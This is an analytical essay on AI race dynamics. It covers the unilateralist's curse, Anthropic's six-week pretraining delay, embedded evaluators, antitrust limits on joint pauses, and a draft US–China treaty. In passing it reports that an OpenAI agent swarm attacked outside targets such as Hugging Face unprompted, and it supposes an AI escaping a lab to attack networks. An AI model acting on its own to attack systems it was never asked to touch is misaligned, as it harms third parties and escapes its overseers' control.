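Building AI also influences other developers. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on this influence, since he expects other companies to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. He concludes that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it didn't exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its example encourages rivals to join both races. He adds that this is a bad tradeoff for anyone who thinks even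 Anthropic's best practices fall far short.

Mowshowitz's objection is hard to dismiss, because it would be odd for competitors to copy a company's safety practices but ignore its speed. However, nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so neither side can measure which influence is stronger.

### "Better us than them"

A developer that accepts that it is replaceable can still argue that it would build AI more safely than its replacement. This argument is subject to a similar curse, because developers that overestimate how safely they would build AI are more likely to act on it.

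Suppose five developers are equally safe, but each makes an independent error when comparing itself with the others, and is as likely to overrate itself as to underrate itself. The chance that at least one believes it is safer than its rivals is 97%. The chance that at least one estimates its advantage at more than one standard deviation of the error is still 57.8%. If developers join the race whenever they think they are the safe ones, the race will attract those that most overrate their own safety.

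Real differences in safety between developers would weaken this effect, because the safest one would then be more likely to judge itself safest. Self-interest would strengthen it. A company that concludes it is the careful one gets to keep its revenue and staff, so it will probably err toward that conclusion more often than away from it.

The remedy for the original curse is to imagine that everyone else has declined. That doesn't help here because rivals are building too, and they probably think they are careful enough. A developer should instead ask what a rival's safety team would write if it had to make the same comparison.

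A developer should also look at what has gone wrong in its own company. Over the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss this as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. This is good advice, and a company that follows it will find it hard to be very confident that it is the safe one.

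Outsiders could make the comparison more fairly because they would have no stake in the answer. In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, independent specialists with roughly the access of an employee. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies, they could judge which was more careful.

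### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued publicly about whether a worried developer should simply stop. The writer Scott Alexander named the position he opposed SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which has three parts:

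- Companies that take the risk seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not other countries do the same.

Alexander agrees that a worldwide pause, his Plan A, would be best. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where Plan A failed. He therefore wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies build up a lead. According to Vitalik, those companies would coordinate their final pause, so even the fallback includes some cooperation.

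In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander objects that SURA ruins Plan C to improve the chances of Plan A. Plan C works best if the leading companies are full of people who worry about alignment, the same people SURA would have leave. Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if one accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. He thinks SURA would hurt even Plan A.

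Mowshowitz concedes that Alexander is right to prepare for the failure of a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He thinks the world should prepare for both success and failure, but doubts that every person or group has to. He tentatively expects that reasonable versions of SURA would slightly help even Plan C if a few more people followed them. He also rejects the idea that SURA fails if Alexander's four claims are false, since there could be other reasons to stop.

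Much of this disagreement is about facts. If ten alignment researchers left Anthropic tomorrow, its next model might be less safe, or the publicity might make every company more careful. There is a little evidence that publicity has this effect. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that company heads began calling for a slowdown after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. But other events at about the same time may have prompted those calls, and one well-timed resignation doesn't show what a hundred would achieve.

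Other critics object on ethical grounds. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. On this view, a developer could not excuse itself by pointing to its rivals. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down when the only safe thing is to stop.

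Häggström's fog comparison leaves out other drivers. If a careless driver were about to tow everyone over the edge, one driver's decision to stop might save nobody. Häggström could answer, much as Solzhenitsyn would, that stopping is right even if it saves nobody, but he would then need to defend that principle as well as the claim that fog is dangerous.

Vitalik uses one of Alexander's older ideas to argue against him. Alexander once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", meaning that it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence works equally well for both, and Vitalik thinks the same is true of Plan C. He finds its tone much wiser than that of openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race, but thinks the two are basically the same plan.

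His objection is partly ethical, but he also predicts that careless developers would follow the same advice as careful ones. Alexander can reply that careless developers would speed up no matter what he advised.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer to Vitalik at length. In it, Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. He never suggested that the better side should surrender if bargaining failed. He likewise dislikes war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert, and would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

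Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it has broken up the cartels' plot, should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another, one country secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction, and a second country builds its own so that it can make the threat first.

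Pace is right that Alexander's examples leave out something important. A careful company could build the AI that kills everyone, whereas a Ukrainian soldier doesn't risk destroying Ukraine by defending it. But in both of Pace's examples the government has already stopped the worse group, while in Alexander's the enemy is still fighting. Each writer assumes an answer to whether a real rival would carry on, so neither set of examples can settle that question.

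If a developer knew that its rivals would stop when it did, Alexander and his critics would all want it to stop. If it instead knew that a more careless rival would build the same thing a few months later, Alexander could support carrying on, while Häggström would still say stop. This disagreement is ethical, and it is the only one that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts. Developers are usually somewhere between these two cases, where the dispute depends largely on how likely rivals are to stop too.

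### Pausing to find out

A developer can learn something about that likelihood by pausing temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

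This conditional pause avoids Alexander's main objections. The company doesn't leave the race for good, and its safety researchers stay. It can also define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than defining one for the whole industry. Under Irving's proposal, the company would invite other companies and governments to improve the definition over time.

Irving argues that persuading a company to promise "We will pause if you do" is no easier than persuading it to pause first. The promise obliges the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses first initially needs to decide only about its own work.

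A simple calculation shows when the attempt is worthwhile. Let c be the cost of a pause that nobody joins, G the net benefit of one that others join, and r the chance that they join. Pausing beats carrying on if:

r > c / (G + c)

If the benefit of a shared pause would be nine times the loss from a failed attempt, a 10% chance of success is enough to break even. This favours short trials, because the loss from a failed six-week pause is much smaller than the loss from a failed two-year one. But a trial also has to last long enough for rivals to notice it, believe it and respond.

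Whether rivals respond to a pause depends on the kind of race. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to wait if the other waits, a visible pause can help the other side trust that its rival will wait. In the earlier example of two countries, each should race if it thinks the other is more than about 56% likely to race. If one country's pause lowered its rival's estimate from 60% to 50%, the rival would do better to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would do better to keep working and pretend to have stopped.

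Irving's own point about ambiguous evidence is a problem at the end of the trial, when the company has to decide whether the others have followed. They may have paused some work, promised more, or stopped one kind of training while expanding another. A company that wants to resume can always find a rival that hasn't done enough. Setting the test and deadline in advance and giving evaluators access to every company involved would help.

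### What rival companies did in September 2026

Events in September 2026 offer some evidence about whether companies follow one another. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within nine hours. ABC News reports that OpenAI also promised to copy one of Anthropic's commitments.

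| Who | What he said | What his company committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the improvement of capabilities | Embedded evaluators, without waiting for others |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific in either report |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators; no stock market listing in 2026 |
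| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | Nothing specific in either report |

Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, but agreeing with an essay requires very little sacrifice. Altman made a larger one by delaying a stock market listing, which he explained by the amount of safety work OpenAI had to do, though the delay isn't a commitment to train models more slowly.

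It is also hard to know how much of this Amodei caused. Axios reported on 1 September, eleven days before his essay, that OpenAI and Anthropic were already slowing some of their work. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and these teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the whole industry, and employees and some senior leaders had signed a joint letter on pacing. The companies may have been reacting to the same attack rather than following one another.

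The spread of embedded evaluators is better evidence of influence. Anthropic committed to them unilaterally, Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, and Amodei later reported that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's decision seems to have influenced others, but a company can host evaluators and still train its next model at full speed, so rivals had much less to lose by copying this than by copying a pause.

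Two critics asked for more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) on 2 September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent further incidents. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they only wanted regulations that suited them.

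The dare was a fair but imperfect test of whether the companies meant what they said, because a company that would gladly slow down together with its rivals might sensibly refuse to do it alone. Berkowitz also observes that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Eleven weeks later, in his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

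Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Using their forecasting model, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate. That is between one and two hours for each day of delayed pretraining.

The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so when pretraining starts in January they will probably be able to use what they learned in December. They can also keep training existing models.

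A wait that slows research itself has a larger effect. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. This assumes the wait applies throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants governments to require would cause estimated delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Lifland calls the assumptions behind these longer figures generous, since they include a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement.

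Häggström's figure for the 14-day rule is higher. If six more generations of Claude come before the process becomes unstoppable, six waits add up to 84 days. He assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits, and still finds that delay hopelessly inadequate. The AI Futures Project's much lower estimate suggests that a good deal of progress would happen during them.

The estimate of two to three days measures only how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. It leaves out the effect of moving 100 people to other work, any influence the delay may have on rivals and lawmakers, and what Anthropic's staff achieve in the six weeks. Stronger security could keep thieves from stealing the next model's weights, and better training could make that model less likely to misbehave, even if it arrived on almost the same day. A commenter on *Amodei Declares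 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) similarly argues that the delay is just one of several costly steps Anthropic is taking.

The small estimate also weakens the argument that a company would fall too far behind if it held back. If six more weeks of safety work before a training run set Anthropic's capabilities back by only a few days, the company lost little ground, and its rivals could do the same with almost as little loss. If Amodei is right that six weeks is a serious sacrifice, the delay is better evidence that a leading company will accept real losses for safety, but it also carries more risk that another company will take the lead. Public tests put OpenAI and Anthropic only about a month apart in September, so a true six-week setback could change which company is ahead.

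Anthropic did not make the length of the delay depend on what other companies do, so it is not a conditional pause in Irving's sense. Rivals therefore have no particular reason to match the delay, and Anthropic has no reason to cut it short if they don't.

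## Shared decision rules and agreements to hold back

Anthropic decided on its six-week delay alone. An actor can also correct for the unilateralist's curse by itself, by raising its own threshold for going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues describe other remedies that need a group, because they change how the decision gets made.

### Ways for a group to decide

Members of a group can start by pooling what they know. If five governments share their data and reasoning about cooling the planet, one with an unusual estimate may discover why it is unusual. But sharing takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sharing can also spread dangerous information. The scientists in the airborne HIV example can't consult every other laboratory without revealing that such a virus is possible. And people often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

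The members can then agree on whose decision they will accept, even if some of them still think it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought", and they discuss several ways to do it:

- The group follows existing laws and institutions. After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, for example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse.
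- One member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the tallest, which works because height has nothing to do with optimism.
- The members hold a majority vote.
- Each member imagines a majority vote and goes ahead only if it expects to win. Members who can't communicate can still do this, but it works fully only if they predict one another's votes correctly.

With the same independent errors as in the earlier examples, five actors would go ahead this often:

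| How the five decide | Harmful project goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good project goes ahead (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead alone | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One member decides for all | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Letting one of five actors decide for the group works much better than leaving each free to act alone, even though the decider is no wiser than the other four. But the decider must be chosen for reasons unrelated to its opinion. In AI, the obvious candidate is the leading company, which may be ahead because it was the most optimistic.

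Averaging does slightly better than voting because it reflects how strongly each member feels, but a dishonest member can manipulate it more easily. Suppose four members estimate a project's value at −1 and the fifth, who wants to go ahead, reports +5. The average is +0.2, so the project proceeds, whereas a vote would reject it four to one.

Both methods help less when the members tend to make the same mistakes, as AI developers may well do. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote wrongly approves the harmful project about 11% of the time, and averaging is only slightly better.

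### Who gets a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues' voting rule gives a vote to everyone who could carry out the project, partly because that group is often easy to identify. For frontier AI, the group would be a handful of companies, which are probably more optimistic about AI than most informed people.

Suppose ten organisations study a project worth −1, and only the five with the most favourable estimates then acquire the means to carry it out. If those five vote, they approve the project 20% of the time, compared with 3.1% for five organisations picked at random. If all ten vote and approval requires six votes, the project goes ahead 0.2% of the time.

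Voting can even worsen the effect of a shared bias. If every voter overestimates the project's value by 1.5 on average, a single voter wrongly approves it 69% of the time, and a majority of five does so 83% of the time. Adding more such voters would push the chance of a mistake toward 100%, which is Condorcet's jury theorem in reverse.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore consider a wider vote. It could include everyone competent to judge the project, whether or not they could carry it out, and could also include everyone the project will affect. If two of three capable actors favour a project but nearly all of the millions of people it affects oppose it, counting only the three seems wrong.

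They also give an argument for limiting a vote to those who will accept its result. In their example, four nations agree to be bound by a vote on cooling the planet, while a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others without being bound itself, and excluding it might encourage nations to accept such votes. But excluding the fifth nation would not stop it from going ahead, so the other four would still need some way to restrain it.

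The moral argument for widening has already come up in the AI debate. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to leaving decisions about frontier AI to a single group of allies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and would give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards.

A wider electorate might know less about AI models, but having more voters can partly make up for that. If their errors were independent, about 85 voters who are each right only 60% of the time would do as well by majority vote as the five in the table. A wider electorate would not necessarily be more cautious, though. A poor country that expects cheap medicine from AI might have more reason than a rich one to vote for going ahead.

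### When one pessimist can block a good agreement

The curse works in reverse when any one member can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays. They also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest belief that a resolution would do harm.

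An agreement to hold back can have the same weakness. Suppose a pause is worth +1, but it takes effect only if all five developers join. Each wrongly judges it harmful 15.9% of the time, so the pause fails 57.8% of the time. This is also the chance that at least one of five actors wrongly carries out a project worth −1, because a developer breaks the pause by carrying out the project. With twelve developers, the pause would fail 87.4% of the time.

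A lone objector can correct for this in much the same way as a lone enthusiast. Before refusing, the objector should ask whether it would still think the pause harmful if it knew that the other four had all studied the pause and wanted to join.

The agreement can also require fewer members:

| Developers that must join | Worthwhile pause (+1) takes effect | Harmful pause (−1) takes effect |
|---|---|---|
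| All five | 42.2% | 0.01% |
| Any four | 81.9% | 0.3% |
| Any three | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Lowering the requirement from five developers to four nearly doubles the chance of a worthwhile pause. But a pause by four developers may achieve little if the fifth builds the same model a month later. A partial pause is enough only when the developers outside it are far behind, or when its members can restrain them, for instance by controlling the supply of chips.

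Developers might also hesitate to join because they fear being the only ones to stop. An agreement can remove that risk by taking effect only after enough members have signed. Before the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, could take effect, it had to be ratified by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. An AI agreement could similarly require both a minimum number of signatories and a minimum share of computing power, so that nobody had to stop until most frontier developers were ready to stop too.

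### Actors that gain by breaking the rules

The remedies so far correct the mistakes of actors that want the best for everyone. Suppose a developer favours a project and loses the vote four to one. If projects worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the chance that the developer was right is less than 1%, so an honest developer has a very good reason to change its mind.

A developer that expects to profit while others bear the harm has no such reason to comply with the vote. The vote may even make cheating more attractive, since four rivals have agreed to hold back. To restrain this developer, the others have to find out what it is doing and make cheating unprofitable.

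Let g be what a cheat gains if nobody notices, s what it loses if somebody does, and d the chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if:

d > g / (g + s)

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough, but if the penalty is only a quarter of the gain, the chance has to be 80%. Inspectors would also have to catch a secret project during training, because a country that had already built a decisively powerful AI might be beyond punishment by the time anyone found out.

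Inspections can also reassure actors that would prefer to wait if others do too. In the earlier example of two countries, each should race if it thinks the other is more than about 56% likely to race. Suppose a country puts that likelihood at 60%, and inspectors who would detect a secret project half the time find nothing. The country should then lower its estimate to 43%, so waiting becomes the better choice. Fairly weak inspections could therefore preserve an agreement between two nervous countries, though they might not deter a country determined to cheat.

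*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mostly considers the harder case, in which a rich and determined state tries to evade the checks. It argues that several imperfect methods could work well together, but warns that verification could become much harder if training needed fewer chips or developers could spread it over many sites.

The main proposals and agreements under discussion in late 2026 differ greatly in how they deal with defection:

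| Arrangement | Who decides | What anyone checks | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Safety practices, training processes, incidents | Evaluators can report it; the company keeps control |
| White House accord | Each company | Internal controls, through internal and external audits | No legal penalty |
| Coordination among democracies | Companies and governments | Common safety standards and speed limits | Depends on the law that governments pass |
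| Draft treaty | The United States and China, each with a veto | Chips, training runs and research | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Nothing yet | Nothing specified |

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require its competitors to do the same.

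The evaluators matter to the other two steps because a company is unlikely to respect a speed limit for long if it can't tell whether its rivals do. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. He argues that evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's employees for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators paid properly by the company's funders are not independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed in 2001.

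In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the broader objection that nobody can rely on the AI industry "to rein in the excesses of the AI industry". He doesn't doubt that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Karpf is right that evaluators who depend on a company's permission can't restrain it if it decides to cheat. They can still catch an honest mistake, since they see the same evidence as the employees and have less reason to interpret it hopefully. But the career incentives he describes would weaken that benefit too. A government could address both problems by paying the evaluators itself and forbidding companies to remove them.

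The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 does not go that far. It is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

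By November, Amodei was asking for a federal law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. This brings him closer to Karpf, though Karpf still thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed in most areas. A company that wanted to sell the same model in every state would have to meet the strictest state's requirements, so the most cautious state could sometimes set the rule for the whole country. This protects against an overconfident federal government but risks letting one overly pessimistic state block something useful.

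He also thinks a company that follows the law should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but adds that liability can't ensure safety by itself, because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost far more.

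### Could American companies legally agree to slow down?

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination among companies would be "legally challenging". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

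Even if a court considered the companies' reasons, it might reject them. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

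The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety standards. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and highest if they all sign one agreement. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

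Alaga and Schuett's scheme also lets a single test result stop everyone, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of developers. If a safe model failed its test 5% of the time, five developers testing independently would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm would do little harm if investigators could quickly identify the error, but a lot if each pause lasted for months.

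Fear of competition law may discourage much milder forms of cooperation too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes joint safety testing and information sharing among the activities at risk. Both pool evidence, which is the least restrictive remedy for the curse. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect such cooperation with an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

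Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse" and offer their own structure for safety talks. Suspicion is reasonable because companies that all slowed down together could spend less on chips, keep their customers and face less pressure to cut prices, which is what members of a cartel want. The same agreement could reduce a real danger and still enrich its members at the public's expense, so the companies' sincerity doesn't settle whether they should get an exemption.

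Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models crossed specified thresholds. Companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. It would also answer much of Karpf's objection, because public officials would set the limits and could punish a company that ignored them. But Felstead considers such a law the least likely solution in the near term, and it would bind only companies within the reach of American law.

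### A treaty that gives two countries a veto

The most detailed proposal for binding other countries too is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that nearly every other state would join.

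The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Otherwise, if training kept getting six times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be trained within the treaty's limit in just over two and a half years.

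An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only if both agreed. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each training run in the middle range. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, two independent vetoes would let through a run worth −1 only 2.5% of the time, but they would block a run worth +1 about 29% of the time. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the worst mistakes are irreversible.

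The same vetoes could make it harder to tighten the treaty in response to a new danger. Scher and colleagues partly solve this by letting the head of the treaty's technical body change some limits immediately when delay would be dangerous. These changes would expire after 30 days unless both countries approved them, which would limit how long one official's mistake could last.

A veto is harder to justify when the country using it is the one under suspicion. Under the draft treaty, a member that suspected another of hiding a project could request a "challenge inspection" of the site. The council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and the host country would then have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model this procedure, lets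 an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft treaty would be stronger with a similar rule.

Scher and colleagues propose other ways to detect cheating. The United States and China would keep using their own satellites and intelligence services, officials could interview researchers, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff by the paper's estimate, which might be few enough to watch. A small group working on a completely different approach to AI would be much harder to find.

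If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to bombing a data centre. A country could take these actions alone, without the council's permission, if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the action afterwards.

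This creates a new unilateralist situation. If five members could each launch an attack whose true value was −1, there would be a 57.8% chance that at least one would wrongly judge it justified. Public statements and later reviews might make members more careful, but they can't undo an air strike. The treaty could reduce the risk by requiring a second country's agreement except when there was clearly no time to ask.

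A country could also leave openly. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable. They acknowledge this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. Finke is concerned with a different danger, that a country outside the agreement will start building a large data centre and overtake the members before they resume development. The fastest such construction so far took about four months. A shorter notice period may persuade more countries to join, but it gives the remaining members less time to respond when one leaves for selfish reasons.

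Finke assumes that the main consequence of breaking an agreement would be damage to a country's reputation, which is a much weaker deterrent than the one in the draft treaty. He also finds that none of the comparable treaties he surveyed has a provision for ending once it has achieved its purpose. He proposes a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming AI development safely. That would give the most pessimistic member less power to prolong the limits indefinitely.

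Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty. They note that Elon Musk has indicated that he is racing because he believes superintelligence would be built even without him. A treaty that people expected to work would remove that reason for racing. It would still need inspectors and penalties to hold back developers that wanted to be first for its own sake.

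### What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China have taken some small steps. In September 2026 the White House announced that it would set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to hold regular talks on AI.

A hotline lets countries pool information, so it is most useful against honest mistakes. For example, if an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Chinese officials without a hotline might think the attack was deliberate. But a hotline doesn't help either country discover what the other wants to hide.

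The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Without a text, each country could interpret its promise as it liked, and neither could easily show that the other had broken it.

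Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to develop in stages. These talks resemble the first stage, which includes a joint declaration by the two leaders. In the next stage, each country would tell the other in advance about its largest training runs, and report every year on its most dangerous systems and the locations of its data centres. Each could check the other's reports against its own satellite images and intelligence, and so learn whether the other was honest before either had agreed to stop building anything.
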